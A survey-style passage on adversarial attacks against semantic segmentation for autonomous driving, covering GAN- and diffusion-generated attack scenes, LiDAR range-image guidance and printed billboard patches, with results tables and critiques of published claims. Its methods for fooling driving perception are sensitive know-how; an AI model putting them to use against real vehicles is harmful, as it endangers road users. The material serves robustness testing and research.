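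AdvSPADE also isn't the only fast attack. It takes 0.25 seconds per image, while AdvGAN takes 0.2 seconds and Metzen and colleagues' universal perturbation needs no new computation for each frame. AdvSPADE can therefore generate four images per second, but a car's camera may deliver 20.

Shen's master's thesis at Purdue University, *Unrestricted Controllable Attacks for Segmentation Neural Networks*, replaces SPADE with DRIT, a generator built around disentangled representations, and calls the result AdvDRIT. It claims a large reduction in FID relative to generators such as Pix2Pix and a 38% improvement in attack success over methods including PGD, on the same two datasets. As in the original paper, the size of the improvement in attack success depends on how strong the PGD baseline was. The results suggest that adding an attack term to a conditional GAN can also work with generators other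 than SPADE.

With the headline corrected, AdvSPADE is roughly as damaging as a competent norm-bounded attack on an ordinary model. That is still a real finding. The generator never saw the validation scenes during training, and it makes one pass per image without any gradients from the target, yet it ruins almost every prediction while its FID stays close to ordinary SPADE's. A fixed set of weights has learned something about the target that holds across hundreds of different street layouts. The result gives no support to the idea that ordinary segmentation models resist norm-bounded attacks and fall only to generated ones. (Adversarially trained models are a separate case, because they have been hardened against perturbations and not against new scenes.)

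### Using the method in practice

AdvSPADE needs a label map for every scene. Benchmarks supply them, but for new footage someone has to draw them or generate them with another segmentation model, as Park and colleagues did for 41,000 landscape photographs from Flickr. In a robustness test, every mistake in a generated map would be wrongly counted as an error by the model under test. The need for a label map also makes the online attack on a car less practical, since the attacker would need a map of the street at that moment and a way to replace the camera's picture with a generated one.

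The tester also needs a trained generator for each domain, since one trained on German streets wouldn't help with abdominal scans. Park and colleagues trained theirs for 200 epochs on Cityscapes, using about 3,000 labelled images and a machine with eight 32 GB graphics cards. Because the training loss depends on the target model, attacking a different model means retraining the generator or relying on transfer, which usually does less damage than a direct attack. If the target's weights are secret, it may help to follow Xiao and colleagues, who trained a surrogate to imitate the target's outputs and kept updating it on the newest adversarial images while the generator trained. On CIFAR10's small photographs, this raised AdvGAN's success rate against one hidden classifier from 10.3% to 78.5%. A segmentation version would need many queries, though each would return a whole label map.

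Image size also limits the test. SPADE's Cityscapes images measure 512 × 256 pixels, a sixteenth of the area of the original photographs. A pedestrian 40 pixels tall in the original is 10 pixels tall in the generated scene, so the test is of little use for measuring how well a model segments distant pedestrians.

The output is always a new scene that keeps the layout of the original photograph and something of its style, but has different cars and shopfronts. This makes the method suitable for measuring how often a model fails on plausible streets, but not for checking whether it could have misread a particular frame from a crash. Poursaeed and colleagues can start from a given photograph by searching for the StyleGAN inputs that best reproduce it, but they demonstrate this on face images, with a classifier as the target.

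A test like this needs a clean counterpart for each adversarial image, and the methods differ in how easily they provide one. In Poursaeed and colleagues' attack, the counterpart is the image before the first step. In AdvSPADE, the attack is in the generator's weights, so the tester has to train a second generator with $\lambda_3=0$ for the same number of epochs and give it the same label maps and noise vectors. Even then, the two images may differ in ways unrelated to the attack.

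The published version of AdvSPADE also has only a crude, untargeted goal, which is to degrade the whole output. A tester concerned about pedestrians the model misses could replace $L_{ATK}$ with a targeted loss on an edited label map that replaces people with road or pavement, and still give the discriminators the original map. The generator would then have to generate people that the discriminators accept but the target model misses. It might also learn to make them so faint that a human would miss them too, so the tester would have to check every success by eye.

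## Steering a diffusion model towards segmentation errors

AdvSPADE stores its attack in the generator's weights, so attacking a different model means training the generator again. A diffusion model builds an image over many steps, so an attacker can leave its weights unchanged and instead push the unfinished image slightly at each step in the direction that makes the target model fail. This technique, called guidance, needs no training but takes more computation per image. Bouras and colleagues used it in July 2026 to attack the segmentation of LiDAR scans.

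### Guidance as an attack on classifiers

Guidance began as a way to control what a diffusion model draws. In 2021 Dhariwal and Nichol nudged each sampling step along the gradient of a classifier's log-probability for the class they wanted. Dai, Liang and Xiao (2023), in *AdvDiff*, turned this into an attack by using the gradient for a wrong class. Their diffusion model receives the true class $y$ as its condition and takes an ordinary step, which gives a slightly less noisy image $x$. The attacker then adds a push:

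$$x' = x + s\,\sigma_t^2\,\nabla_x \log P(w\,|\,x)$$

Here $P$ is the probability from the target classifier, $w$ is the wrong class, $\sigma_t$ is the amount of fresh noise in that step, and $s$ is the guidance strength. The condition keeps the image looking like, for example, a mushroom, while the pushes lead the classifier to label it as $w$. After a complete run, AdvDiff shifts the starting noise along the gradient at the finished image and samples again, five times in all on ImageNet.

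The earlier *AdvDiffuser* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2023) instead runs a PGD attack inside each sampling step. Dai and colleagues argue that PGD disturbs the sampling and lowers image quality. They reimplemented AdvDiffuser and measured an FID of 26.8 for its images, compared with 16.2 for AdvDiff and 12.3 without an attack. Both attacks fooled a ResNet-50 classifier on over 95% of images.

### The LiDAR attack, step by step

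Each pixel of a range image corresponds to one direction from the sensor, with the vertical angle given by its row and the horizontal angle by its column. Bouras and colleagues took a published diffusion model that draws range images from label maps, and added a surrogate segmentation model $g$. Both stay frozen. The diffusion model works on a compressed encoding of the image, the latent $z$, and one scan takes 50 steps:

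1. The attacker draws random noise $z_T$ and picks the label map $y$ of a real scan.
2. The diffusion model predicts the noise $\hat\epsilon_t$ in the current latent, given the label map. Removing it gives an estimate of the finished latent, $\hat z_0 = (z_t - \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\hat\epsilon_t)/\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}$.
3. A DDIM step (denoising diffusion implicit model, a sampler that can run without fresh randomness) mixes the estimate with the predicted noise at the next lower noise level: $z^{\text{ddim}}_{t-1} = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_{t-1}}\,\hat z_0 + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_{t-1}}\,\hat\epsilon_t$.
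4. For the first 25 steps, that result goes straight into the next step. From then on, a decoder turns it into a range image, the surrogate segments the image, and the attacker computes a loss $L_{\text{adv}}$.
5. The gradient $g_t$ of the loss with respect to the latent gives the direction of the push:

$$z_{t-1} = z^{\text{ddim}}_{t-1} + s\,\frac{g_t}{\|g_t\|_2}$$

6. After the last step, the decoder outputs the finished range image.

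Dividing by the gradient's length makes every push exactly $s$ long. AdvDiff's factor $\sigma_t^2$ wouldn't work here, because it is zero in a sampler that adds no noise. (AdvDiff has a separate version for DDIM.) But the pushes don't get smaller once the attack has succeeded. *VENOM* (Kuurila-Zhang, Chen and Zhao, 2025) deals with this by turning guidance off as soon as the image fools the classifier and back on if later steps undo the error. This switching and a running average of past gradients together lowered FID from 36.1 to 14.5, with most of the improvement coming from the switching. A segmentation version would need a threshold for success, such as a share of wrong pixels.

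The decoder normally replaces each part of the latent with the nearest entry in a fixed codebook. A tiny change in the latent usually leaves that entry the same, so the gradient would be zero. Bouras and colleagues therefore skip this replacement when they compute the gradient. They also don't send the gradient back through the diffusion model, which saves memory.

The untargeted mode raises the average cross-entropy over $\Omega_{\text{valid}}$, the set of labelled pixels:

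$$L_{\text{adv}} = \frac{1}{|\Omega_{\text{valid}}|}\sum_{(i,j)\in\Omega_{\text{valid}}} \text{CE}\big(g(z)_{ij},\,y_{ij}\big)$$

where $g(z)$ is the surrogate's output for the decoded latent. This is the same loss that makes plain PGD waste effort on pixels that are already wrong, and normalising the gradient changes only its length. A masked or reweighted loss might do more damage at the same $s$, but Bouras and colleagues tested only cross-entropy.

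In the targeted mode, the loss covers only the pixels of one source class, and the pushes lower their cross-entropy with respect to a class the attacker has chosen. In the one example shown, the goal is to turn road into pavement. Of the pixels the model labelled as road without the attack, 35.8% became pavement, 13.1% took some other class and 51.1% stayed road. The loss has no term for the rest of the scene, and some pixels outside the road changed too. A tester interested in pedestrians the model misses could add a background term like the one Metzen and colleagues used.

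### Why guidance starts late

An early latent decodes to an image close to noise. The surrogate learned from clean scans, so its gradient on such an image is not very informative. Dai and colleagues had the same problem with classifiers and found guidance ineffective in the early steps. Starting the attack later also lets the diffusion model settle the layout of the scene first, which should help the scan match its label map.

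Another remedy is to run the surrogate on the predicted finished image instead of the noisy one. *NatADiff* (Collins, French et al., 2025) does this, although it still leaves the earliest, noisiest steps unguided. *ScoreAdv* (Huang and Tang, 2025) does it when attacking models that compare two images. The LiDAR attack already computes $\hat z_0$ in step 2 but gives the surrogate the noisier $z^{\text{ddim}}_{t-1}$. Bouras and colleagues suggest training a surrogate on noisy range images instead, which would require some of the training that guidance was meant to avoid.

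### The clean counterpart

The sampler adds no randomness after the initial noise, so a second run from the same noise and label map with guidance off gives a clean counterpart to the guided image. The two runs are identical for the first 25 steps, and any later difference comes from the guidance. The tester only has to rerun the last 25 steps, whereas AdvSPADE requires a second trained generator.

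The counterpart also shows how often the target model fails on generated images without any attack. Kuurila-Zhang and colleagues generated images of ImageNet objects without an attack, and ResNet-50 classified only 40% correctly. This rose to 72% after they removed ambiguous class names such as "drake". Dai and colleagues count an image as adversarial whenever the predicted class differs from the class given to the generator, so the remaining 28% of VENOM's clean images would already count as successful attacks under their definition.

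On the LiDAR data, the clean results are much worse. The two target models, CENet and RangeNet++, were trained on real SemanticKITTI scans. On the clean generated scans, CENet's mIoU was 9.19% and RangeNet++'s was 18.91%. The table gives the IoU (%) of the four classes that Bouras and colleagues list for both models, on the clean scans and on their counterparts from the strongest attack, with CENet as the surrogate.

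| Class | CENet, clean | CENet, $s=10$ | RangeNet++, clean | RangeNet++, $s=10$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 42.1 | 1.2 | 68.5 | 16.6 |
| Road | 65.7 | 35.6 | 66.2 | 9.0 |
| Pavement | 37.4 | 11.2 | 44.8 | 12.5 |
| Building | 13.4 | 9.7 | 43.6 | 29.1 |

For CENet they also list fences and traffic signs, which both scored below 2% before the attack. The mIoU of 9.19% implies that the remaining 13 classes, including pedestrians and cyclists, averaged about 1%. The experiment can't show whether the attack hides pedestrians, because CENet hardly finds any in the clean scans.

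Bouras and colleagues therefore report the relative fall in mIoU from the clean counterpart. They say this measure doesn't depend on the absolute quality of the segmentation, which seems too strong a claim. A relative fall is fair for comparing attacks on the same generated scans, but CENet's 64.2% fall under guidance at $s=10$ is a drop of only 5.9 points, mostly from cars, road and pavement. The result might differ for a model that segmented every class well.

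### Results on SemanticKITTI

The main experiment used 1,024 label maps from a held-out drive, with CENet as the surrogate and RangeNet++ as the transfer target. Bouras and colleagues applied FGSM and SegPGD to the clean generated scans, so all the attacks started from the same scenes.

Two metrics measure realism, and lower is better for both. The Fréchet Range Image Distance (FRID) is a version of FID that uses features from RangeNet++ and compares generated scans with 1,024 real ones. The Chamfer distance between two scans, once they are converted to 3D points, is the average distance from each point to the nearest point in the other scan. Here it compares each attacked scan with its clean counterpart, so it measures how far the geometry moved.

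| Attack | CENet mIoU drop (white-box) | RangeNet++ mIoU drop (transfer) | Chamfer distance | FRID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | – | 106.9 |
| Guidance, $s=3$ | 25.7% | 18.7% | 0.52 | 98.6 |
| Guidance, $s=6$ | 46.8% | 40.1% | 1.02 | 108.6 |
| Guidance, $s=10$ | 64.2% | 58.4% | 1.38 | 136.1 |
| FGSM, $\epsilon=0.016$ | 54.3% | 45.9% | 0.23 | 109.8 |
| FGSM, $\epsilon=0.063$ | 61.3% | 65.7% | 1.08 | 135.5 |
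| FGSM, $\epsilon=0.120$ | 63.2% | 77.5% | 2.39 | 207.5 |
| SegPGD, $\epsilon=0.004$ | 53.3% | 21.7% | 0.10 | 106.9 |
| SegPGD, $\epsilon=0.016$ | 91.6% | 60.0% | 0.18 | 107.8 |
| SegPGD, $\epsilon=0.120$ | 98.0% | 69.9% | 0.77 | 133.4 |

Bouras and colleagues base their main claim about realism on a comparison of guidance at $s=10$ with FGSM at $\epsilon=0.120$. The two do about the same white-box damage (64.2% and 63.2%), but guidance has a lower FRID (136.1 against 207.5) and a lower Chamfer distance (1.38 against 2.39). The comparison is correct but uses FGSM's largest budget. At about half that budget, FGSM's white-box damage falls by only two points, and FGSM transfers better than guidance (65.7% against 58.4%), with a slightly lower FRID and a lower Chamfer distance.

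SegPGD at $\epsilon=0.016$ beats guidance at $s=10$ in every column of the table, even though it ran for only 20 steps, while a thorough baseline uses 300.

The claim about transfer has a similar problem. Bouras and colleagues point out that guidance at $s=6$ transfers nearly twice as well as SegPGD at $\epsilon=0.004$ (40.1% against 21.7%), with similar white-box damage and FRID. But SegPGD's step size was 2.5 times that entire budget, which is a poor setting. With a budget of 0.016, SegPGD's transfer reaches 60.0%, with an FRID of only 107.8.

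Some of the budgets are also hard to interpret. The largest pixel change they measured for SegPGD at $\epsilon=0.004$ was 0.028, seven times the budget, and they don't explain why.

The strength $s$ does work as a dial, and the starting point is a second one. Starting earlier or later changes the result as follows:

| Strength | Guided steps | White-box drop | Transfer drop | FRID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
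| $s=6$ | last 37 | 53.6% | 51.2% | 123.2 |
| $s=6$ | last 25 | 46.8% | 40.1% | 108.6 |
| $s=10$ | last 25 | 64.2% | 58.4% | 136.1 |
| $s=10$ | last 12 | 50.5% | 36.0% | 117.2 |

Many weak pushes and a few strong ones did similar damage to CENet (53.6% and 50.5%), but the weak ones, which started earlier, transferred much better. Early pushes probably change the shape of the scene, which affects both models, while late ones mostly adjust details that affect the surrogate. A tester who can't read the target model's weights should therefore start earlier and accept some loss of realism.

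Bouras and colleagues also swapped the models' roles. With RangeNet++ as the surrogate, the white-box drop was 46.4%, close to CENet's 46.8%. FRID, now computed with CENet features, rose from 1.43 to 1.97. They describe 1.97 as close to the clean value, though it is 38% higher.

### Would a sensor record these scans?

Range images have the advantage of storing only one distance per direction, so a scan can't contain a point hidden behind another, as it could if an attack moved 3D points freely. In principle, every set of distances corresponds to some arrangement of surfaces.

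Real scans are more constrained than that. Some surfaces return no signal, solid objects have continuous surfaces, and the next scan has to show the same objects from a slightly different position. Bouras and colleagues do not test for any of these properties. At $s=10$ the largest change to a pixel was 2.00, apparently the full width of the scale, so some pixels went from one extreme to the other. Such a change is harmless if the edge of a car moved by one pixel, but it could also be a stray point in mid-air.

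FRID can't settle the matter. Guidance at $s=3$ has an FRID of 98.6, lower than the 106.9 for no attack. Bouras and colleagues call the two statistically indistinguishable, in which case the gap of 1.7 between $s=6$ and the clean scans can't mean much either. They computed FRID with features from RangeNet++ because the attack didn't use its gradients, but they also test transfer on RangeNet++. An attack that confuses the model may shift its features and raise FRID even if the scan looks normal. This can't be the whole explanation, since SegPGD at $\epsilon=0.016$ transferred well and barely raised FRID.

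They also show one scene in which guidance leaves surfaces smooth while FGSM and SegPGD, both at $\epsilon=0.120$, leave visible noise. A comparison with SegPGD at $\epsilon=0.016$ would be more useful, because at that setting it did more damage than guidance and changed the geometry far less.

So the evidence supports only the narrower claim that weak guidance keeps a scan about as close to real data as the generator's ordinary output. To show that a sensor could record the scans, a tester would have to compare their missing returns and surface smoothness with those of real scans, and generate several consecutive frames. An attacker would also need to get the distances into the car, either by replacing the sensor's data or building objects that produce them.

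### Transfer or a changed scene

Another objection, from Collins and colleagues, is that guiding with an ordinary classifier's gradient hardly changes the image, so the result amounts to a norm-bounded perturbation of the clean counterpart. This doesn't seem to apply to the LiDAR attack. At $s=10$ the guided scans differ from their counterparts by 0.13 per pixel (root mean square), more than the 0.10 for FGSM at its largest budget.

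With changes that large, the scan may no longer match its label map, and an apparent error may be a correct prediction for the changed scene. Good transfer doesn't rule this out, because a scene that really has changed will appear to fool every model. RangeNet++'s road class is fragile, since even SegPGD at $\epsilon=0.004$, which hardly moves anything, cut its road IoU from 66.2% to 30.7%. That may explain why RangeNet++ lost more of its road IoU under guidance than CENet did, although the attack used CENet's gradients, so the larger loss doesn't show that the scenes changed. Finding out whether they did requires checking the scans against their label maps.

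The research on classifiers has the same difficulty. Kuurila-Zhang and colleagues judged that AdvDiffuser and another attack, SD-NAE, produced invalid images in nearly half of cases, and they attribute the attacks' high transfer rates to this. They concluded that a fair comparison would require people to remove the bad images. Reported success rates for AdvDiffuser and AdvDiff, both built against ResNet-50, also vary a great deal from paper to paper:

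| Results reported by | AdvDiffuser, on ResNet-50 | AdvDiff, on ResNet-50 | AdvDiff, transfer to Inception-v3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dai and colleagues | 95.4% | 99.8% | 14.9% |
| Kuurila-Zhang and colleagues | 31.4% | 98.8% | 60.7% |
| Collins and colleagues | – | 99.6% | 35.0% |
| Huang and Tang | 91.4% | 92.1% | 47.2% |

Some variation is normal because the groups used different generators and settings, but much of it may come from images that don't show the right object. In Collins and colleagues' tests, AdvDiff with random target classes had transfer rates between 26% and 40% for every combination of surrogate and target, including adversarially trained targets. VENOM's clean images, from the same type of generator, had an error rate of 28%, so these transfer rates are about what one would expect if most of the errors would have happened without an attack. Collins and colleagues' clean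 baseline can't separate those errors from the ones the attack caused, because it consists of real photographs, which had an average error rate of 5.7%.

NatADiff reached an average success rate of 68.2% in its untargeted mode, compared with 45.7% for AdvDiff. It averages the classifier's output over several transformed copies of the image, which weakens small perturbations tied to one model. This averaging should also work for segmentation. NatADiff also adds features of the wrong class through a prompt that names both the correct class and the wrong one. In a street scene, this could put a new object where the label map has road, making the label map wrong.

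### From point clouds to camera images

Bouras and colleagues name one direct predecessor, a 2026 attack by Wang, Wu and colleagues on the segmentation of 3D point clouds for driving. Like the range-image attack, it pushes the sampling steps with the gradient of a segmentation loss, but only the point-cloud attack keeps its result within geometric constraints. Earlier, *On Adversarial Robustness of Point Cloud Semantic Segmentation* (Xu, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) compared how well point cloud segmentation models resist attack, and *Transferable 3D Adversarial Shape Completion Using Diffusion Models* (2024) generated adversarial point clouds by completing partial ones.

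According to Bouras and colleagues, earlier diffusion-based unrestricted attacks on segmentation covered only 3D point clouds. The only example they give of an unrestricted attack on camera images is AdvSPADE, which uses a GAN. The 2026 diffusion attack on online map construction works with camera images, but the model it attacks draws road boundaries rather than labelling every pixel.

The method is not specific to LiDAR. A camera version would need a diffusion model that generates street scenes from label maps and a surrogate that segments photographs. The results would probably be easier to interpret, since a good segmentation model reached an mIoU of about 0.62 on SPADE's clean street scenes, far above CENet's 0.09 here. Each image would take 25 gradient computations, compared with 900 for SEA, but each computation would have to go through the decoder as well as the segmentation model.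 Memory could be the bottleneck for full-size street photographs.

A tester could also start from a labelled photograph. *SCA* (Pan, Chen and colleagues, 2024) recovers the noise from which a diffusion model would reproduce the photograph, then adjusts that noise within a limit to make a classifier fail. For segmentation, the photograph's own label map could serve as the ground truth, provided that nothing in the scene moves or disappears. *SCA* illustrates this risk with an earlier attack of the same kind, which removed the woman from a photograph of a sled. Such a change would make the label map wrong, even though the classifier's label might still be correct.

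## Testing driving models with physical objects and edited scenes

On a road, a realistic attack is one that the camera can record from a real scene, at several distances and angles and in whatever light there is. A billboard covered in coloured noise can meet this test, even though it looks odd. AdvSPADE's generated scenes can't, however natural they look, because an attacker would have to replace the camera's picture to show them to a car, and someone with that much access has easier ways to cause a crash.

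*Inspect, Understand, Overcome* (2021), a survey of AI safety methods, lists distance, angle, weather and lighting as distortions that affect physical attacks. Attackers usually respond by concentrating the whole perturbation in one area, called an adversarial patch. The patch can take any colour because no budget $\epsilon$ limits the size of the perturbation, but the attack can't change the rest of the image.

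### Optimising a patch over many views

The most thorough early test on segmentation comes from Nesti, Rossolini and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Semantic Segmentation for Autonomous Driving*. They looked for one patch $\delta$ that works on any photograph, and each round of their optimisation runs as follows:

1. Change the patch's appearance at random, with noise and sometimes brightness and contrast. Call the changed patch $\zeta(\delta)$.
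2. Draw a random placement $\eta$, which sets the patch's position and size, and paste the patch over that part of a training photograph $x$.
3. Run the segmentation model $f$ on the result and compare its output with the label map $y$.
4. Add up the gradients over many photographs and draws, move the patch's pixels in that direction, and clip them to valid colours.

Writing $g$ for the pasting step, the patch they seek is

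$$\delta^* = \arg\max_\delta\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\zeta,\eta}\; L\big(f(g(x,\zeta(\delta),\eta)),\,y\big)$$

This technique is called expectation over transformation (EOT), and Nesti and colleagues adopted it from work on classifiers. On Cityscapes they used 250 training photographs, scaled the patch to between 80% and 120% of its size, and moved it from the image centre by at most half its width and height. They kept the range narrow so that the optimisation would converge. The view from a passing car varies much more, since a real billboard is tiny when it first appears in the distance and is at the edge of the frame by the time the car passes it.

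The loss ignores the pixels under the patch, because the attacker wants to change the rest of the scene. It splits the other pixels into those that the model still gets right and those that it already gets wrong, computes a gradient for each group, and rescales both to length 1 before combining them:

$$\gamma\,\frac{\nabla_\delta L_{\text{right}}}{\|\nabla_\delta L_{\text{right}}\|_2} + (1-\gamma)\,\frac{\nabla_\delta L_{\text{wrong}}}{\|\nabla_\delta L_{\text{wrong}}\|_2}$$

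Here $\gamma$ is the share of outside pixels that the model still labels correctly. If it starts with 90% of them correct, the correct pixels get a weight of 0.9 in the first step. Once most are mislabelled, the mislabelled pixels get the larger weight, which never happens under SegPGD's schedule. In a test on ICNet, a model meant for real-time use, this loss levelled off after about 25 epochs, while plain cross-entropy was still improving slowly after 200 epochs, or nearly six hours.

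Two more terms deal with printing. A smoothness loss penalises differences between neighbouring pixels, because printers and cameras blur fine noise away. A non-printability score penalises colours that the printer can't produce. According to the supplementary material (2022), the smoothness loss was crucial for physical use, and the printability score made so little difference that its weight was zero in the experiments.

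### Using the geometry of one street corner

An attacker usually knows where the billboard stands. The scene-specific version of the attack therefore replaces the random placements with the correct ones, using CARLA, an open-source driving simulator that reports the exact position of the camera and the billboard. A point $p$ on the billboard appears in the picture at

$$p_{\text{pixels}} = K\,T_{\text{world}\to\text{camera}}\,T_{\text{billboard}\to\text{world}}\;p$$

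where the $T$s rotate and shift coordinates and $K$ describes the lens. (The result still has to be divided by the point's distance along the camera's axis.) The attack projects the billboard's corners this way for every training image and warps the patch to fit.

The same geometry determines how quickly a patch shrinks in the image as distance increases. With CARLA's default 90° field of view and an image 2048 pixels wide, an object $w$ metres wide that faces the camera from $d$ metres away appears $1024\,w/d$ pixels wide. Nesti and colleagues' simulated billboard patch was 7.5 metres wide, so it appears 768 pixels wide at 10 metres and 154 at 50. It consisted of 300 × 150 printed squares of 2.5 cm each. Beyond about 26 metres, each square is narrower than a camera pixel, so neighbouring squares blur together. Nesti and colleagues found that patches with too many or too few squares worked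 less well.

### From Cityscapes to a printed poster

The attack seriously reduced segmentation accuracy on Cityscapes photographs when the patch was pasted in digitally. These are the mIoUs for a patch of 200 × 400 pixels, which covers 3.8% of the picture. The random patch is unoptimised noise and shows how much accuracy is lost merely because a patch blocks part of the view.

| Model | No patch | Random patch | Optimised over random placements | Optimised for one fixed placement |
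|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICNet | 0.78 | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| BiSeNet | 0.69 | 0.61 | 0.29 | 0.21 |
| DDRNet | 0.78 | 0.71 | 0.59 | 0.42 |
| PSPNet | 0.79 | 0.73 | 0.23 | 0.00 |

PSPNet, the only model here not built for real-time use, failed completely under the fixed patch. The fixed patch was unsurprisingly also the strongest against every other model, because it was easier to optimise.

The order reversed in the CARLA simulator. Nesti and colleagues fine-tuned the three real-time models on simulated images, put the patches on virtual billboards at three places in a town, and rendered them in the simulator. Each table cell gives the mIoU in scenes 1, 2 and 3.

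| Model | Random patch | Fixed placement | Random placements | Scene-specific |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICNet | 0.51 / 0.64 / 0.63 | 0.51 / 0.64 / 0.63 | 0.49 / 0.61 / 0.59 | 0.48 / 0.61 / 0.59 |
| BiSeNet | 0.44 / 0.60 / 0.47 | 0.42 / 0.60 / 0.46 | 0.36 / 0.58 / 0.46 | 0.31 / 0.58 / 0.45 |
| DDRNet | 0.51 / 0.62 / 0.65 | 0.50 / 0.62 / 0.65 | 0.46 / 0.52 / 0.58 | 0.46 / 0.49 / 0.59 |

The patch with the fixed placement now does almost nothing. A tester who had only the Cityscapes results would have picked the wrong attack.

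The patches that do work in CARLA are much weaker than those on Cityscapes. On Cityscapes, the patch optimised over random placements lowered the mIoU of the three real-time models by 0.12 to 0.32 more than random noise did. In CARLA, even the scene-specific patch lowered it by only 0.02 to 0.13 more, with a mean of about 0.06. In the rounded scores, the scene-specific attack beats random placement in four of the nine combinations of scene and model, ties in four and loses in one, although Nesti and colleagues say it wins in almost all of them.

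For the physical test, the researchers drove through their city with a dashboard camera, optimised a patch for ICNet over random placements on 1,000 of the images, and printed it as a 1 × 2 metre poster. The poster changed a significant area of the predicted label map, while a random poster did not, but parts of the picture far from the poster stayed correct. The effect grew as the car came closer. The footage had no label maps, so the researchers could not calculate mIoU or measure how much weaker the attack was on the street than in the simulator.

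Size is probably a large part of why physical patches have so much less effect than digital ones. With a camera like CARLA's, the poster would have to be about 5 metres away to cover as many pixels as the digital patch on Cityscapes. A roadside object also appears at the side of the picture, whereas the digital patches were near the middle, where they can affect more of the scene. Printing, shadows and daylight alter the colours. In the real-time models, a patch also mostly affects the area around it.

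Part of the drop in CARLA may come from the scoring. The models kept all the Cityscapes classes, and classes that never occur in the simulated town usually score zero with or without a patch. These zeros lower the average IoU and also shrink any fall that a patch causes in it. Reporting IoU separately for each class that occurs in the town would give a fairer comparison.

Nesti and colleagues write in the paper that these results call into question the practical relevance of such attacks on driving. But in the supplement they write that the printed patch might represent a dangerous threat, and they point out that legal billboards are larger than the poster. One poster tested on one model can't settle how dangerous these attacks are, but it does show that a printed pattern can change the labels a model assigns near it on a real street. *On the Feasibility and Generality of Patch-based Adversarial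 Attacks on Semantic Segmentation* (2022) reports another physical demonstration in a simpler setting, where a printed patch made a model label a cylinder as a cube.

### Two billboards, and one class at a time

*On the Real-World Adversarial Robustness of Real-Time Semantic Segmentation Models* (Rossolini, Nesti and colleagues, 2022) extended the same group's tests. On Cityscapes, splitting the patch into two with the same total area usually strengthened the attack. At the largest size, ICNet's mIoU fell to 0.21 with two patches and 0.43 with one. These scores exclude the pixels under the patches, so they aren't comparable with the ones above. Splitting the patch did not help against BiSeNet at the two smaller sizes.

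The CARLA tests used two full-size billboards, which doubled the area. The scene-specific patches then beat patches optimised over random placements in all nine combinations, although their mean advantage over random noise rose only from about 0.06 to 0.07. The patches optimised over random placements lost nearly all their effect, with a mean advantage of 0.01. So knowing the geometry matters much more with two billboards than with one.

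They also tried to change a single class, either by making the model label road as pavement or by making it label each pedestrian pixel as the nearest other class. The table shows the IoU of the attacked class before and after the attack, first with a new pair of patches for every image and then with one pair for the whole validation set.

| Attack | ICNet | BiSeNet | DDRNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Road to pavement, per image | 0.96 → 0.81 | 0.96 → 0.07 | 0.97 → 0.00 |
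| Road to pavement, all images | 0.98 → 0.94 | 0.98 → 0.37 | 0.98 → 0.12 |
| Hide pedestrians, per image | 0.48 → 0.19 | 0.56 → 0.30 | 0.65 → 0.26 |
| Hide pedestrians, all images | 0.76 → 0.73 | 0.85 → 0.70 | 0.89 → 0.88 |

One pair of patches used for all images hardly hides pedestrians, while Metzen and colleagues' universal noise, spread over the whole image, hid 92% of pedestrian pixels. Pedestrians can appear anywhere in the frame, and a patch has to affect them from wherever it is placed. Road is an easier target because it is nearly always in the same place. A real billboard falls between the two cases in the table, since it has to work on every frame as a car approaches it, but not on other streets. None of these experiments tested the pedestrian attack under those conditions.

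Strong patches are fairly easy to detect. Rossolini and colleagues add up the unusually large activations inside the model, and for BiSeNet this score perfectly separated patched from clean images in their Cityscapes test set. Patches optimised to also keep the score low lost most of their effect. The printed poster is harder to detect because printing weakens both the attack and the activations. For the street test they suggested a lower threshold, which would flag about 1% of clean images. Detection also gives no guarantee, unlike the certified patch defences discussed under retraining.

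### Does one patch work on several models?

An attacker who puts up a billboard rarely knows which model the passing cars run. In Nesti and colleagues' Cityscapes tests, patches built for one model lowered another model's mIoU by 0.02 to 0.09 more than random noise did. Patches built for ICNet or BiSeNet transferred better to DDRNet than their summary suggests, lowering its mIoU to 0.62, close to the 0.59 reached with DDRNet's own patch. In CARLA, transfer was practically zero.

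Shekhar, Devkota and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-Model Transferability of Adversarial Patches in Real-time Segmentation for Autonomous Driving*, found even less transfer on Cityscapes. They optimised a 200 × 200 pixel patch (1.9% of the image) for each of seven models and tested every patch on every model. Aggarwal, Tomar and colleagues (2026), in *OmniPatch*, built a single patch of the same size that was meant to transfer between models. They optimised it first against SegFormer and then against SegFormer and PIDNet-S together, with a penalty when the two models' gradients pointed in different directions. They also tested the patch on models that they had not used in the optimisation.

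| Model | Random patch | Own patch (Shekhar) | Best patch from another model (Shekhar) | OmniPatch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIDNet-S | 0.865 | 0.779 | 0.863 | 0.730 |
| PIDNet-M | 0.862 | 0.732 | 0.861 | 0.739 |
| PIDNet-L | 0.900 | 0.791 | 0.898 | 0.753 |
| ICNet | 0.656 | 0.620 | 0.654 | – |
| BiSeNetV1 | 0.711 | 0.651 | 0.712 | 0.641 |
| BiSeNetV2 | 0.684 | 0.299 | 0.684 | 0.604 |
| SegFormer | 0.812 | 0.449 | 0.810 | 0.678 (smaller images) |

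OmniPatch clearly transfers better than any patch in the earlier study. It also does more damage to PIDNet-L than the patch made for that model, even though it never used PIDNet-L's gradients. This is suspicious, because a patch made for a model should normally damage it more than a patch made for others. Placement is one likely explanation. Shekhar and colleagues always put the patch at the centre of the image, while OmniPatch goes where SegFormer is least certain, which in Cityscapes means near poles. Aggarwal and colleagues found that this placement helped, so the gap between the two studies reflects both a better patch and a better position. The two BiSeNets are a better test of transfer than PIDNet-M and PIDNet-L, which belong to the same family as PIDNet-S. The BiSeNets lost about 6 and 8 points.

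Neither study used a printed patch or a simulator. Shekhar and colleagues call their attack realistic because they scale, crop and flip the photographs during training, but they paste the patch on afterwards, always at the same size and facing the camera. This is close to the fixed placement that failed in CARLA. OmniPatch varies the patch's scale, rotation and position, but its creators say the patch is easy to notice and still needs physical testing. *Adversarial Manhole* (2024) tries to make a patch less noticeable by disguising it as a manhole cover. It attacks depth estimation and segmentation together and was tested in simulation.

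### Convolutional and transformer models

SegFormer is a transformer, so it uses attention, which lets every part of the image influence every other part directly. A convolutional network mainly combines information from nearby pixels. A small patch might therefore do more damage to a transformer, and most of the evidence from patch attacks suggests that it does.

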